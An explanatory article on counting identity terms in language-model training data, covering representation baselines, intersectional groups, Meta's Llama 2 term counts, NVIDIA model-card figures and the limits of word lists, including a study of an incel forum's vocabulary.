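# Measuring how social groups are represented in text training data

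## Counting social groups in training text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of text, called its training corpus. Developers train it first on a large, general collection, the pretraining corpus, and then on smaller, more specialised ones. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes pretraining as learning from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, books, news and other documents. No team could read that much text, and the documents have no labels for the people they describe. Researchers who want to know how women, Muslims or transgender people are represented in the corpus therefore search for words that name those groups and count the matches.

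One practical reason to count social groups in training text is that a model may handle badly what its corpus seldom contains. For example, some nonbinary people use neopronouns, recent coinages such as "xe" and "ze", in place of "he" or "she". *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of whether models can use the pronouns a person has declared, reports 220 times as many masculine pronouns as "xe" forms in C4, a widely used corpus of web text. Models at the time were far from reliable with neopronouns, and Tang et al. (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, attribute the lower accuracy to this rarity. Models show a similar gap in cultural knowledge. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models that accurately answered everyday questions about the United States did worse on questions about Ethiopia. But the Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, and weak Amharic alone could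 explain some of the drop. Neopronouns are also grammatically unfamiliar as well as rare, so neither comparison isolates rarity as the cause of poor performance.

Other researchers count social groups because they worry about how models depict people. A representational harm is damage a system does through how it describes a group. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define three forms: stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces such harms partly to pretraining data that contains hateful language, subtler bias in wording, and too little text representing particular cultures. A word count can detect this shortage but reveals little about bias in the wording.

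Even a shortage is not erasure by itself. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), cite an earlier definition of erasure as a "lack of adequate representation", which does not specify what would be adequate. They define erasure as de-emphasizing a person, group or topic compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce an unjust pattern. A meeting summary that omits one employee's contribution may qualify, because a reader can picture a better summary that includes it, but a translation does not qualify for omitting something the original never contained. Liu and colleagues are concerned with the output of systems. If their definition also applies to corpora, anyone who says a group has been erased from a trillion-token corpus has the demanding task of describing what a better corpus would contain.

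### Mentions, portrayal and authorship

In this literature, "representation" can mean how often writers mention a group, how they portray it (for instance, by writing about Muslims mainly in stories about terrorism), or how much of the corpus the group's members wrote.

The number of times a corpus mentions a group and the amount of text written by its members can vary independently. A corpus could hold millions of mentions of transgender people, most of them in news reports about legislation, and very little text by transgender writers. A nurse in Lagos could keep a blog for ten years without using a word that names her nationality or gender. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that the quality filters developers use to discard web pages skew the remaining text away from in-group perspectives and towards uninformed outside ones. Such a filter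 might leave the number of mentions almost unchanged.

Searching for group names measures how often the text mentions each group. Researchers can also study how groups are portrayed by examining the words near each match. The method is poor at measuring which groups wrote the text, because people seldom identify their own group in what they write.

### Terms and units

An identity term is a word or phrase that names a social group or a member of it, such as "female", "Muslim" or "transgender". Researchers sort these terms by axis, a dimension of identity such as gender, religion or age. Some terms don't fit a single axis. *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, gives the example of "Hausa women", which belongs to both the ethnicity and gender axes. In Ghana, "Northerners" can mean people from a region and also the particular ethnic groups who live there. A term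 list, or lexicon, is the full set of identity terms that researchers search for in a count, with each term assigned to a group.

Researchers mainly report matches as a token count, which is the number of times a term occurs, or as a document share, which is the percentage of documents that contain the term at least once. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, a single document that repeats "Muslim" 200 times adds 200 to the token count but only 0.1 percentage points to the document share. A few long documents about a group can therefore greatly raise its token count, while a passing reference adds as much to its document share as a whole biography does.

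Neither unit shows whether a match refers to the group. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which contained 4.5 billion tokens. "He" occurred over 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million times and "they" 4.9 million times. A large fraction of the uses of "they" were the ordinary plural, so its similar count to "she" doesn't mean that nonbinary people were as well represented as women. The neopronouns "xe", "ze" and "ey" occurred 4,500, 7,400 and 2,900 times, and most of those uses had no meaningful connection with gender either. The raw counts therefore overstate how often nonbinary pronouns were used, by an amount that can't be determined from the counts alone.

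Counts of identity terms also run low for groups that writers treat as the default and usually leave unnamed, however many people in the text belong to them. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) draws on the sociolinguistic idea of markedness, which distinguishes these "unmarked" groups from "marked" ones, which writers usually name when they describe a member. A journalist may write "a female surgeon" or "a gay footballer" but see no need for "male" or "straight" in the opposite case. A corpus in which "Black" precedes "man" more often than "white" does may still describe mostly white men.

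### Choosing a baseline

A count becomes a judgement only by comparison with something. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, express the comparison as a representation ratio:

R = p / p∗

Here p is the group's share of whatever the researcher has counted, and p∗ is its share in the baseline, the distribution the researcher compares the count with. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The group may be defined on one axis or several. Shieh and colleagues calculated the ratio for characters in short stories that five language models wrote in 2023. They inferred race from first names and used the US census as the baseline for most groups. White characters had a median ratio of about 1.25 in classroom stories and 1.34 in workplace stories. The ratio for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander characters in workplace stories was 0.66, and for nonbinary characters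 overall it was 0.10. These figures describe model output, but the formula works equally well on a corpus.

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of p∗. Suppose a search for the names of five religions finds 1,000 mentions in a corpus, and 40 of them name one small religion. Its observed share is 0.04. If its followers make up 2% of the population, the ratio against the census is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, so the religion appears twice as often as its size would suggest. If the researcher instead expects each of the five religions to receive an equal share, the same 40 mentions give a ratio of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, so the religion appears a fifth as often as expected.

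Either baseline can be called "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the term from early survey sampling to current debates about data, and find that it has never had one settled meaning. Sometimes it means that groups appear in a sample in the same proportions as in the population. In machine learning it can also mean that every subgroup is represented equally, so that a model has enough data on each to perform well on all of them. These two aims conflict for small groups because, as Chasalow and Levy point out, a model may perform worse on a small group even when the data include it in exact proportion.

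Using a census as the baseline also requires choosing a population. English-language web text comes from many countries, and the US census describes only one of them. Even an accurate match may not be desirable. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended the practice with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. The insurers' opponents replied that the figures could change, and that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the figures were. Anyone who thinks the present distribution is unjust could object in a similar way to a corpus that matched today's population perfectly.

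Using equal shares as the baseline avoids having to choose a population, but the results then depend heavily on the term list. If the researcher in the example above adds a sixth religion that the corpus never mentions, the equal share falls from 20% to 16.7% and the ratio for the small religion rises from 0.2 to 0.24, even though the text hasn't changed. A researcher can also publish the raw figures without a baseline, which is defensible as long as they don't call the figures low or high.

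### Groups on more than one axis

Most of the groups discussed so far are single-axis groups, such as women or Muslims. An intersectional group, such as Black women or older gay men, combines two or more axes. The term comes from Crenshaw (1989), *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, a study of how American courts treated Black women who sued their employers.

In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's seniority-based layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court allowed the plaintiffs to argue race discrimination or sex discrimination but refused to hear a combination of the two. It feared that a combined claim would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". It saw no sex discrimination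 because the company had employed women for years before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company.

Crenshaw argued that this reasoning took white women's experience as the standard case of sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard case of race discrimination, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person may be hit by a car from any direction or by several at once. She said Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, and often through race and sex discrimination combined. Sometimes they experience it specifically as Black women, in a form that is more than the sum of race and sex discrimination. She called analyzing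 one dimension at a time the single-axis framework, and argued that adding Black women to an analysis already built on that framework would not fix the analysis.

She also noticed the effect in ordinary language. People who say "Blacks and women" may intend to include Black women, but the context often suggests that they do not, and that "women" means white women. In markedness terms, white is the unstated default for "women". A corpus count of "women" has the same defect, because it does not show which women the writers meant.

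A hypothetical example supports her objection. Suppose a population is half women and one-tenth Black, with Black women making up one-twentieth. If a corpus describes 1,000 people, of whom 500 are women and 100 are Black, the representation ratio is exactly 1 for both groups. But if only 10 of the 100 Black people are women, the ratio for Black women is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Counts by gender alone or race alone would not reveal this. Chasalow and Levy make the more general point that no sample can be a perfect miniature of its population, because it would have to match every joint distribution, meaning every combination of characteristics, as well as each characteristic alone.

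Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* (1983), illustrates the statistical side of the problem. The court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the firm because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman. She therefore had to prove her case from data on Black women alone, without the firm's overall figures on women or its figures on race. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts, and promoting just two would have brought them to the expected number. The sample was too small to show a statistically significant disparity even if one existed.

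Researchers who count combined groups in text, such as Black women, run short of data because the number of combinations grows quickly as they add axes such as race and gender. Five axes with five groups each give 25 single-axis groups but 3,125 combinations that specify all five axes. As the number of combinations grows, each one has fewer mentions. A combination with too few data points to support a reliable estimate is called a sparse intersection.

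### The SoUnD framework

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research guide to analysing how people appear in unlabelled text and images, gives the clearest account of what a researcher should count. It groups the analysis under three questions. The first is who is in the data, which covers personal information, faces, and signs of social identity such as identity terms, pronouns and dialect. The second is what is in the data, which covers topics, offensive or sexual content, and the origin of the documents. The third is how the two are associated, for example which topics and how much toxic language appear alongside each group's name.

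These questions match the meanings of representation set out above fairly well. Identity terms measure mentions, and associations measure portrayal. No question measures authorship directly, though those about dialect and document origin come closest.

For each analysis, Díaz and colleagues list the task, effort, dependencies, expected output and a possible response. The "Social Identity Terms" analysis calculates what proportion of a text refers to different social groups, "considering unitary and intersectional groups", where "unitary" means defined by a single characteristic. They rate the effort as low and name one dependency, a list of identity terms. They justify the analysis by citing work that links under-representation of darker-skinned people in image data to worse pedestrian detection. They add that intersectional analyses use smaller subsets of the data and need "sufficient data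 points".

The entry treats combined groups the same way as single-axis ones, which makes it unusually explicit about what a full count would include. Díaz and colleagues set no minimum for "sufficient", however, so a researcher with 40 mentions of older gay men has no rule for deciding whether to analyse them. Their 2024 conference version adds that acceptable disparities between groups may shift as social concerns change. They also do not explain how to recognise a combined group in running text. The simplest method is to look for documents that contain both "Black" and "woman", but a news story about a Black senator and a woman who interviewed him contains both words and may not mention a Black woman. The low effort rating is fair for the search itself, but compiling the term list and interpreting the matches take more work.

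In a worked example, Díaz and colleagues took the position of a team that wants to reuse C4 and is concerned about its treatment of older adults. Old-age terms occur 110,000 times in the corpus. The words most strongly associated with "elderly" included "dementia", "alzheimer" and "frail". Those for "ageing" included "wrinkles" and "collagen", and the related topics included skin care. Díaz and colleagues conclude that the representation of older age is both low and skewed. They note that removing the negative passages would take little work but would leave even less text about older people, so they suggest that teams with the resources collect or generate more.

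The evidence that the representation of older people is "skewed" is stronger than the evidence that it is "low". Readers can inspect the associations, but the authors give the figure of 110,000 without a count for younger people or a census share, and rely on agreement with earlier research. The choice of terms also affects the portrayal somewhat. "Ageing" names a process that happens to everyone, so a page that uses the word to sell anti-wrinkle cream may not describe any older person.

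The 2024 version adds a count of gendered pronouns in C4, with about 80 million masculine and just under 50 million feminine. Díaz and colleagues did not count nonbinary pronouns because they could not reliably separate singular "they" from plural. None of their examples reports a frequency for a combined group, such as older women, although they call for one in their own entry. They warn that trying every combination of analyses would produce more results than anyone could use, and advise starting with general questions and narrowing down.

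Díaz and colleagues chose not to supply a canonical list of identities to search for because they regard social identity as unstable. They observe that a single clue can point to different groups in different places. Hispanic surnames, for example, are common in both Latin America and the Philippines. People also face discrimination along different lines in different cultures, so a list drawn up for the United States may omit divisions that matter in India. Vocabulary changes over time as well, so a list of disability terms from today would differ from one made thirty years ago, and no list can include a category that has no name yet. In support, they draw on the idea that representativeness is specific to a time and a place, which Chasalow and Levy quote from Nohr and Olsen, two contributors to a debate among epidemiologists.

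These are good reasons, but they make the counts harder to compare. Feminine forms make up roughly 38% of the gendered pronouns in the C4 count and about 24% in the 2021 Wikipedia count. Some of this difference may come from the word lists rather than from the web giving women more room than Wikipedia does, because the C4 count also includes "him", "his", "her" and "hers", while the Wikipedia count covers only "he" and "she".

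## Identity terms in the training data of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical report on its family of language models of the same name, includes a count of the identity terms in their pretraining corpus. The corpus contains 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, and almost 90% of its documents are in English. The researchers counted these terms because biased training data may lead to biased output, and because they wanted to be open about what the models had learned from. They had also decided against filtering the corpus further, partly because heavy filtering can accidentally erase some groups.

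The Llama 2 models are long out of date, but Meta published enough numbers for readers to check how the count of identity terms works and where it is easy to misread.

### How Meta made the count

The term list came from HolisticBias, a set of nearly 600 American English descriptors that Smith, Hall and colleagues compiled to test models for bias (*I'm sorry to hear that*, 2022). A descriptor is a word or phrase that can accompany a noun for a person, such as "Catholic", "transgender" or "with dementia". Touvron and colleagues measured how many documents contain each descriptor and sorted the descriptors into five axes. They printed the five most frequent terms for each axis, after removing a few by hand.

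HolisticBias has 13 axes, including age, disability and social class, but the published Llama 2 tables have no figures for older people, disabled people or combined groups.

The list contains only descriptors, so it omits the most ordinary words for women and men. Smith and colleagues keep "woman", "man", "grandmother" and similar nouns on a separate list and join them to descriptors to form test sentences. A news story about a woman who runs a bakery therefore counts toward the gender figures only if it contains "female" or another gender descriptor. This helps explain why only 5.91% of documents contain a term on the gender and sex axis.

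### Two denominators

Meta's figures for the five axes were as follows. The last column, which is not in the original, adds up the five terms.

| Axis | Share of all documents with any term on the axis | Five terms shown, as a share of those documents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 5.91% | female 50.0%, male 39.1%, feminine 5.4%, transgender 4.2%, masculine 3.1% | 101.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 6.67% | gay 14.8%, lesbian 4.3%, lgbt 4.0%, lgbtq 3.6%, queer 3.5% | 30.2% |
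| Nationality | 14.83% | american 69.4%, indian 16.5%, chinese 16.3%, korean 5.1%, mexican 4.9% | 112.2% |
| Race and ethnicity | 19.51% | european 20.7%, african 11.5%, asian 7.4%, latin 6.2%, indigenous 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Religion | 7.93% | christian 33.2%, religious 28.8%, spiritual 20.6%, catholic 15.4%, jewish 13.0% | 111.0% |

The percentage for an axis is a share of all documents, but the percentage for a term is a share of the documents that mention its axis. To find how much of the corpus contains a term, a reader has to multiply the two:

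share of all documents = share within the axis × share of documents with any term on the axis

For "transgender" this gives 0.042 × 5.91%, or about 0.25% of documents (one in 400). Reading the printed 4.2% as a share of the corpus would overstate the figure by a factor of about 17.

The conversion can also reverse a comparison between terms from different axes. "Asian" is more common than "gay", appearing in 1.44% of all documents compared with 0.99%. Before the conversion, the figure for "gay" is twice as high, at 14.8% compared with 7.4%.

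Touvron and colleagues conclude that the corpus has a Western skew, citing the 69.4% of nationality references that contain "American" and the fact that "European" and "Christian" are the leading terms for race and ethnicity and for religion. English web text probably does lean towards the West, but the 69.4% is weak evidence of it because the term list inflates the figure. Smith and colleagues kept the list manageable by including only nationalities of countries with relatively many emigrants living in the United States. Their first version has "American" and the terms for ten other countries, none of them in Europe or Africa. A document about French or Nigerian politics would not count towards the nationality column unless it also mentioned one of the listed countries. Adding "French" and "Nigerian" to the list would enlarge the column and lower the percentage for "American". The converted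 figure, 10.3% of all documents, would not change, so it is safer to quote.

### Words missing from the display

Touvron and colleagues removed "straight", "white" and "black" from the lists of the top five terms because writers often use these words for something other than a social group, as in a straight line or a black car. They also removed a few terms that appeared under both gender and sexual orientation. They do not state whether the total for each axis still includes the removed words. Judging from the published figures, the totals seem to include them, and these words probably make up most of the total for sexual orientation.

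The five terms shown for sexual orientation add up to 30.2%, so at least 69.8% of the documents in that column, or about 4.7% of the whole corpus, contain none of them and must contain another term from the same axis. Any other term eligible for the list could be no more common than "queer", which is fifth at 3.5%. Filling the gap would take about twenty terms that common, with no two in the same document. The first version of HolisticBias has only 17 terms on this axis, including rare ones such as "demisexual". That version lacks "lgbt", so Meta seems to have used a later one, which may be longer. Even so, a much simpler explanation is that the total includes documents containing "straight". The axis also includes "pan", "ace", "poly" and "bi", which have other meanings too and may have added to the total.

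The other columns fit this explanation. The percentages for the terms shown under gender, nationality and religion add up to more than 100% in each column, which is possible because one document can contain several terms. Race and ethnicity is the only other column that falls far short of 100%, at 49.5%, and Meta removed "white" and "black" from it.

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of bias in language models, searched several public corpora for the HolisticBias descriptors. It was also done at Meta, by a team that included some of the Llama 2 researchers. In Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, "white" appeared in 8.66% of documents, "black" in 7.73% and "european" in 4.73%. If the same order holds in Llama 2's corpus, "European" leads the race column only because Meta removed "white" and "black". "European" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a law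 or a football league as easily as a person.

The 6.67% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the corpus discusses sexual orientation. The five terms shown appear in at most 2.0% of all documents. The inflated total would also explain the odd result that more documents seem to mention sexual orientation than gender or sex. The converted figures for single terms are unaffected. Counting documents that contain "straight" lowers the printed percentage for "gay", but multiplying by the inflated total cancels the effect, so the 0.99% figure for "gay" remains correct.

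Touvron and colleagues observe that all five terms shown for sexual orientation relate to LGBTQ+ identities. This is partly because they removed "straight" from the list of terms they counted. "Heterosexual" is on the list and has no common second meaning, so it is probably missing from the five because of markedness, the tendency to leave the default category unstated.

### Pronouns and an unclear caption

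Meta also counted pronouns in the English-language text. The published table gives 75.23% for gender pronouns overall, 28.45% for "she" and its forms, 50.73% for "he" and its forms, and 86.38% for "they" and other pronouns that do not specify a gender. The caption does not make clear what the last three figures are percentages of. It says that 75% of all documents contain gendered pronouns, then adds, "Within this subset, 28% of all documents contain She pronouns", so the 28% could be a share of either that subset or all documents.

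If the printed figures are percentages of the subset, they need the same conversion as the identity terms. "She" forms then occur in 21.4% of all documents, "he" forms in 38.2% and "they" forms in 65.0%. If the printed figures are percentages of all documents, they need no conversion.

The subset is the more likely base for the percentages. If the total and its parts were shares of the same documents, a total of 75.23% could not include a part of 86.38%. The total might cover only "he" and "she", but their shares add up to 79.18%, so only about 4% of documents would contain both. If the two occurred independently, about 14% would contain both, and a document that mentions a man is surely more likely than average to mention a woman too.

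The uncertainty does not affect the comparison between "he" and "she". On either base, about 1.78 times as many documents contain "he" forms as contain "she" forms. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore learn less about contexts that mention "she" and may write "he" more often, but they do not test this.

### The same words in other corpora

Esiobu and colleagues searched 642 million documents from Common Crawl and three smaller corpora: OpenWebText2 (web pages that Reddit users had linked to), the English Wikipedia, and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They reported their figures as shares of all documents. The table compares some of their figures with those for Llama 2, converted to the same measure. The conversion of the Llama 2 pronoun figures assumes that the original percentages were shares of the subset.

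| Term | Llama 2 | Common Crawl | OpenWebText2 | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| female | 2.96% | 3.49% | 2.69% | 3.75% | 0.94% |
| male | 2.31% | 2.70% | 2.24% | 2.50% | 1.05% |
| transgender | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.54% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| white | removed | 8.66% | 9.32% | 6.29% | 3.65% |
| black | removed | 7.73% | 6.62% | 5.44% | 4.02% |
| european | 4.04% | 4.73% | 4.14% | 4.95% | 2.02% |
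| asian | 1.44% | 1.59% | 1.20% | 2.02% | 0.65% |
| christian | 2.63% | 3.35% | 2.09% | 3.04% | 0.40% |
| jewish | 1.03% | 1.35% | 1.08% | 1.36% | 0.21% |
| muslim | not shown | 1.15% | 1.58% | 0.83% | 0.23% |
| "she" forms | 21.4% | 26.58% | 23.63% | 14.37% | 7.23% |
| "he" forms | 38.2% | 47.86% | 52.53% | 39.45% | 27.33% |
| "they" forms | 65.0% | 71.04% | 65.19% | 33.90% | 59.87% |

Llama 2's corpus resembles Common Crawl, though most identity terms are somewhat rarer in it. The pronouns are rarer by a similar amount if their percentages are based on the subset of documents. If the percentages were based on all documents, the pronouns would be more common than in Common Crawl. This is a further, weaker reason to prefer the subset.

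The choice of source affects some groups far more than others. "Transgender" is over four times as common in OpenWebText2 as in Wikipedia, while "female" is less common in OpenWebText2 than in Wikipedia. "Muslim" is more common than "jewish" in OpenWebText2 but less common in Common Crawl and Wikipedia. OpenWebText2 is built from pages linked on Reddit, where users share a lot of news, which may explain both results. A developer who added more Wikipedia text to a corpus would unintentionally change the share of documents that mention these groups.

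Unlike the Llama 2 team, Esiobu and colleagues kept the ambiguous words "white" and "black" in their table and warned that they often refer to colours. They did the same with age terms. "Old" appears in 14.52% of Common Crawl documents, "young" in 11.94% and "senior" in 5.45%. The figures for "old" and "senior" overstate how visible older people are on the web, because "old" also describes houses and jokes, and "senior" describes managers. "Elderly", which nearly always refers to people, appears in only 1.04%. Keeping ambiguous words with a warning is the better practice, because readers can see how much of a total depends on them.

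Esiobu and colleagues took their pronoun lists from the paper on PaLM, a 2022 language model from Google, and quote its results: 41% of data points contained "they" pronouns, 30% "he" pronouns and 14% "she" pronouns. All three shares are lower than in Common Crawl, but a "data point" may not be the same length as a web document, and shorter texts contain fewer different words. The ratio of "he" to "she", which is less sensitive to length, is about 2.1 for PaLM, 1.8 for Common Crawl, 2.2 for OpenWebText2, 2.7 for Wikipedia and 3.8 for Hacker News.

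None of these tables shows how many documents mention a combined group, and readers cannot work it out from the separate figures. In Llama 2's corpus, "female" appears in 2.96% of documents and "asian" in 1.44%, so the share that contains both could be anything from zero to 1.44%.

### Why "female" outnumbers "male"

Whether women appear under-represented or over-represented in Llama 2's corpus depends on whether one counts pronouns or identity terms. More documents contain "he" than "she", but more contain "female" than "male". Relative to a baseline of equal shares, the representation ratio for women is roughly 0.72 by pronouns and 1.12 by these two descriptors.

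Touvron and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect markedness, and Esiobu and colleagues propose the same explanation for their own corpora. English speakers use "he" or "she" for almost anyone they mention more than once, but they often add "female" where they would leave "male" unsaid. A reporter might write "the pilot landed his plane safely" but "the female pilot landed her plane safely". The pronouns in these sentences are balanced, but "female" appears once and "male" not at all. Pronouns are therefore a better measure of how often women and men appear in the text, while "female" and "male" better reflect how often writers treat gender as worth pointing out.

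In all four corpora, "female" is at least twice as common relative to "she" as "male" is relative to "he", as markedness would predict. For every 100 Hacker News documents with a "she" form, 13 contain "female", while for every 100 with a "he" form, 4 contain "male". The corresponding figures are 13 and 6 in Common Crawl, 11 and 4 in OpenWebText2, and 26 and 6 in Wikipedia. Hacker News fits the pattern even though "male" is slightly more common there than "female" overall. The site mentions so few women that "female" could be rare even if writers used it for a large proportion of them.

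This evidence is still indirect, because the documents that contain "female" may not be the ones that contain "she", and "female" can also describe a spider or an electrical connector. Reading a few hundred matches and recording what each refers to would be a better test.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

At least one large developer, the chipmaker NVIDIA, still publishes figures of this kind in its model cards, the fact sheets that accompany its models. It gives a few results in prose, whereas Meta printed tables of terms. In the card for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, NVIDIA reports that over 85% of samples across its main datasets contain no explicit mention of a demographic class such as age, gender or ethnicity. About 12% mention gender, but only 0.9% of samples from financial data do. References to men alone significantly outnumber references to women alone. The most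 frequent ethnic labels include "White", "Two or more" and "Black or African American". "Two or more" is a category from American official statistics that people are unlikely to use in prose, so either the data contain many statistical tables or NVIDIA sorted mentions into official categories instead of counting exact words.

For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model from August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) found no explicit demographic mention in 64% to 99% of samples, depending on the source. In two large document collections, "White" made up 43–44% of ethnicity mentions.

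In the ROBBIE count, Esiobu and colleagues found "female" in more Common Crawl documents than "male". But in the card for a model released in December 2025, NVIDIA reports that references to "male" significantly outnumber those to "female" in Common Crawl and in a related news collection. Although the two teams used different selections of Common Crawl, a difference in method seems the likelier cause of the disagreement. NVIDIA mentions the accuracy of an "embedder", a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, so it may have classified whole passages. A story about a man would then count as male even if the word "male" never appears, and the results would be closer to a pronoun count. NVIDIA gives no list of terms with its figures, so outsiders cannot check this.

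NVIDIA's sample is also small. Its 3,000 texts per dataset are enough to estimate how often text mentions gender at all, but not to study small groups. If "transgender" were as common in one of these datasets as in Llama 2's corpus, NVIDIA could expect to find it in seven or eight texts. It might find no texts that mention a combined group such as older transgender women.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement of this requirement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a field for other characteristics of the data, such as demographic ones. Providers need to complete it only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. In its August 2026 summary for the Nemotron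 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA used that field to list subjects such as law and medicine and to note that much of the text is synthetic. It gave no demographic figures there, although it had already published some in its model cards. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 summaries by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found vague and missing information.

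## What word lists leave out

A term list can distort a count in two ways. It can miss mentions of a group, and it can match words that have nothing to do with the group. A simple equation combines the two errors:

observed count = true mentions × share of them the list catches + false matches

Suppose a corpus mentions two groups 10,000 times each, and a researcher counts the mentions with a word list. The list contains nearly all the common words for the first group and matches 90% of its mentions. Writers use more varied words for the second group, so the list matches only 50%. If there are no false matches, the researcher counts 9,000 mentions of the first group and 5,000 of the second. The researcher then reports that the corpus mentions the first group 1.8 times as often, although the difference comes entirely from the list.

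False matches can hide the passages that a word list misses. If the terms for the second group also match 4,000 passages about something else, both counts come to 9,000. The researcher concludes that the two groups are equally common, which is correct only by accident. In addition, 44% of the passages collected for the second group are irrelevant to how it is portrayed.

False matches are fairly easy to estimate, because a researcher can read a few hundred matched passages and count the errors. Missed mentions are much harder to find. If 1 document in 400 mentions a group and the list matches half of those documents, only about 1 in 800 of the unmatched documents contains a missed mention. A researcher would have to read about 80,000 unmatched documents to find 100 that mention the group.

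Missed mentions and false matches are both worse for combined groups. A search for older gay men has to match a term for age, a term for sexuality and a term for gender in the same passage. If the list finds 80% of mentions on each axis and the misses are independent, it finds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the passages. Combining terms also creates new kinds of false matches, such as "a woman in a black dress" in a search for "black" and "woman".

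### The vocabulary of an incel forum

Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are people, nearly all of them men, who say they cannot find sexual partners. Their forums are known for hatred of women and for inventing words. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry and colleagues, 2023) counted identity terms in 6.2 million comments posted on one of the largest of these forums between November 2017 and April 2021. The study is an unusually direct measure of how much a general word list can miss.

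The initial list of 19,050 terms combined the identity terms from a commercial text-analysis program with terms common in hate speech and terms that LGBTQ+ and neurodiverse people use online. Only 7,244 of the terms, or 38%, appeared in the forum.

To find words that their list lacked, Yoder and colleagues trained a word embedding on the comments. A word embedding assigns each word a series of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. If forum members write "foids" where other people would write "women", the two words end up close together. Yoder and colleagues looked up the 30 words nearest to each of the 30 most frequent terms on their list, and the 30 words nearest to the average position of each group's terms. They excluded words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times and reviewed the rest by hand. This produced 84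 new terms, including "foids" and "femoids" (insulting names for women), "manlets" (short men) and "ethnics".

Adding the new vocabulary to the original 19,050 terms raised the number of mentions found by 37.8%, from 6.46 million to 8.91 million. Mentions of women, men and neurodiverse people increased the most, and almost a quarter of all mentions of women were insults coined by the community. The original list would therefore have understated how much the forum discusses women and missed much of the most hostile language about them.

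The figure of 8.91 million may be too high, because the new terms include "holes", "traps" and "betas", which have ordinary meanings, and Yoder and colleagues do not report how many of the new matches were wrong. It may also be too low, because the comments contain more than 1,500 words with the string "cel", many of them names for types of incel, such as "tallcels", and the researchers examined only the 100 most frequent. The cut-off of 1,000 uses affects the counts for small groups most. Leaving out a new word for women that occurs 900 times barely changes the total for women, but a new word used that often for a small group could account for most of the group's mentions.

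Yoder and colleagues also compared the incel forum with 3.4 million posts from white supremacist sites and found that the forum mentions women much more often. But they had looked for new words only in the incel comments. White supremacists have their own jargon, so the expanded list probably catches a smaller share of mentions on their sites. The difference may well be real, but a list built from one corpus tends to exaggerate it.

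### How the forum study counted "white women"

When a term named a combined group, Yoder and colleagues counted it once for each part, so "white women" added one mention to "white" and one to "women". This is reasonable for single-axis totals, because leaving out mentions of white women would make the total for women too low.

The rule doesn't record when two groups are mentioned together, though. A forum that wrote "white women" 100 times would get the same totals as one that wrote "women" 100 times and "white people" 100 times separately. Adding the group totals also overstates the number of mentions, because each combined phrase counts toward two of them.

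This matters for a forum whose members talk constantly about race and gender together. In a separate analysis, Yoder and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find the adjectives attached to each group's names. "White" came first in the list for women. Because a parser links each adjective to the noun it describes, "a woman in a black dress" would not be counted as a mention of a Black woman. The researchers published only ranked lists of adjectives from this analysis, but they could have used the same method to count mentions of white women, and tallying phrases such as "white women" separately would have taken little extra work.

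Some combined groups also have their own names. One of the most frequent new terms on the forum is a one-word slur for Asian women. A researcher who searched for "Asian" near "women" would miss every use of it.

### Two general-purpose lists

Few researchers build a new list for every corpus, and many borrow HolisticBias, the list Meta used in its count for Llama 2. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls it a "foundational resource" for evaluating fairness. Smith and colleagues, who built HolisticBias, wrote the first terms themselves. They then added relevant words from each term's 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, and synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Finally, they asked people from the groups concerned for comments and additions. More than two dozen took part, including specialists in racial justice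 and in the language of disability, and members of Black, Latinx, LGBTQ+, and Asian American and Pacific Islander communities. Reviewers also marked some terms as disliked ("wheelchair-bound") or disputed ("Latinx").

The result has 594 terms on 13 axes. Twelve of the axes describe people, and the other consists of invented words such as "blicket", which test how a model handles words that were not in its training data.

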